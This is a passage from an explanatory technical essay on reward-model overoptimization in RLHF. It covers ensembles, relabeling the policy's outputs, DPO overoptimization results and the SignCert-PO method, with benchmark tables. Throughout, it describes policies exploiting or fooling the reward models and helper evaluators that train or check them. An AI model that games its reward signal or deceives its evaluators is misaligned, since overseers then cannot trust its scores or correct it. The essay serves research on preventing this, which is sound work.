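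Ono and colleagues found that a three-member ensemble with a variance penalty did worse than a single reward model on all four summarization tests but better on both tests of general instructions. They made each member smaller so that the ensemble's total size matched the single model's, which may explain some of the worse results. Larger reward models did not help the smallest policy either.

A developer can use the transfer test described earlier to decide whether an ensemble is worthwhile. If a second reward model seldom gives false high scores to the same inputs as the first, an ensemble should remove many of these errors. If most of the errors transfer, the developer needs better training data or a different kind of evaluator.

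### New labels on the policy's own outputs

Human labels can reveal an error that every reward model shares. The developer optimizes for a limited number of steps, asks people to compare the policy's latest answers, retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons, and then resumes optimizing. This loop suits tasks where people can recognize a bad answer and the developer can afford to keep collecting comparisons.

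Labelers can only correct the answers they see. If 1 in 1,000 answers is a serious exploit, labeling 1,000 random answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The policy in the heavy-tailed example exploits the reward model only once in 100,000 answers, which lowers the chance to 1%. A developer should therefore send labelers the highest-scoring answers as well as a random sample.

Some methods try to update the reward model without new labels. Ono and colleagues describe a 2025 method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, that weights each original comparison by how likely the current policy is to produce such answers. This makes better use of the existing labels, but the method has no comparisons to reweight if the policy starts writing something that appears in none of them.

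### Whether limited optimization is enough

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that lack of robustness is a problem for most proposals to align AI systems with human aims. Many of these proposals use a helper model to train or check the main model. The essay subjectively rates the risk that the main model will exploit the helper as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, and low to medium for imitating human examples and for tools that only inspect a system.

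According to the essay, better models probably won't solve the problem automatically. It cites an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program was trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power and won 97% of its games against KataGo. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will do so afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. It therefore recommends work on alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helper models.

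One objection is that ordinary RLHF already tolerates reward models that rely on non-robust features. The reward model doesn't have to withstand every attack, because the policy optimizes against it only a little before new labels arrive. Each round of labels corrects the latest exploits and allows a little more optimization, and a KL penalty helps keep the policy within the region that the labels cover. On this view, poor robustness only means that training needs more labels. RLHF is also commercially successful, and it seems to need fewer labels as models improve.

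The reply in the essay's defence agrees with much of this for tasks that people can judge. If the loop fails on those tasks, the policy may just move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. The disagreement is partly about how many labels the loop needs. The number could grow exponentially as tasks get harder if people have to correct most exploits one by one, but it might grow only linearly if the reward model generalizes well from corrections. Labeling may also be too slow when a policy has to learn a new skill, which takes many more training steps than refining one it already has.

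Retraining the evaluator is also difficult when outputs are too complex for people to judge. Proposals for such tasks give people AI helpers, but if a misleading output fools both, no one will provide the label needed to correct the evaluator. So even if limited optimization works for chat answers, it may not work for a long proof or a large program.

Experiments on repeated correction give mixed evidence. Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped succeeding after two rounds of retraining, which suggests that a modest number of corrections can be enough. But when Nguyen and colleagues retrained a digit classifier 15 times on its fooling images, their search still found new ones. Their search is a harsher test than RLHF because it could produce any image, while a KL penalty keeps a policy much closer to its starting point. Neither experiment measured how the number of human labels needed grows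 with task difficulty, which is the quantity in dispute.

### Training without a separate reward model

The same objection holds that a developer can avoid the problem altogether with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), so the reward can be written in terms of the policy:

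r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO substitutes this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy directly on that loss. It therefore never optimizes the policy's answers to raise a fixed evaluator's score.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that such methods overoptimize anyway. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4's judgments as the reference. As the policies moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β allowed a large KL divergence, the policies performed best after a quarter of the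 training data, and further training made their summaries worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss, which leaves too much undetermined. The loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each comparison. If training makes both answers ten times less likely, the loss does not change, but the freed probability has to go to other answers, which nobody has compared. The policy may therefore start writing answers that its training data neither supports nor rules out.

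Length accounts for part of the problem. It explained more of the variation in the implicit reward in smaller policies and in those with a smaller KL budget. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not stop the decline. A policy's accuracy at ranking comparisons also only weakly predicted how well it wrote, so developers who use DPO need a reference score as much as those who use reinforcement learning.

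Dropping the reward model therefore does not solve the problem, though this result does not show that non-robust features cause the decline. DPO could still suit a developer who wants a simpler training process and can stop early.

### Changing how the policy uses the scores

Ono and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and change the policy update. They use Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean from each score but does not divide by the standard deviation. If an error in the reward model gives the resulting advantage the wrong sign, the update reinforces a bad answer or discourages a good one.

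Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily the sign could flip. For answer j, the smallest change to the weights w in the reward model's final sum, wᵀh, that can reverse the sign of its advantage has the length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖,

where h again stands for the numbers in the last internal layer and h̄ is their average over the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Suppose that two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, and that their distances from the group's average are 1 and 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first answer keeps 80% of its advantage, while the second gets a factor of −1, so the update makes it less likely even though it scored above average.

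The developer sets ε by choosing what share of answers should get a negative factor. In a test of different group sizes, this share was 40%, so the method reversed the reward model's assessment of those answers.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with the ensemble and with two methods that handle uncertainty differently. AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization*, estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model but needs that model's training data. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained. The table shows how often the reference model rated each policy's answers above human-written ones.

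| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
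| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On the instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning made both policies worse than before, while SignCert-PO improved them. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six columns, but its lead for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policies was small compared with the variation between runs. Several results for the ensemble and BSPO come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also used the same reference model's win rate to choose every method's settings, so the final figures are probably somewhat too high for all the methods.

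The method adds almost no computing time. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, its final reference score was higher than the peak score of ordinary training, so it did better than a perfectly timed early stop. It still needs a KL penalty, since its reference score also collapsed at β = 0.001. The benefit shrank as the reward model was trained on more comparisons.

SignCert-PO is less likely to help with a false feature that the reward model weights heavily. If an answer differs from its group's average in only one feature, the distance in the formula cancels and Δ equals the size of the weight on that feature. A large weight on apologies would then look reliable, whether or not apologies improve the answers. SignCert-PO and an ensemble's variance penalty both detect scores on which slightly different reward models would disagree, so both can miss a false feature that all those models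 share.
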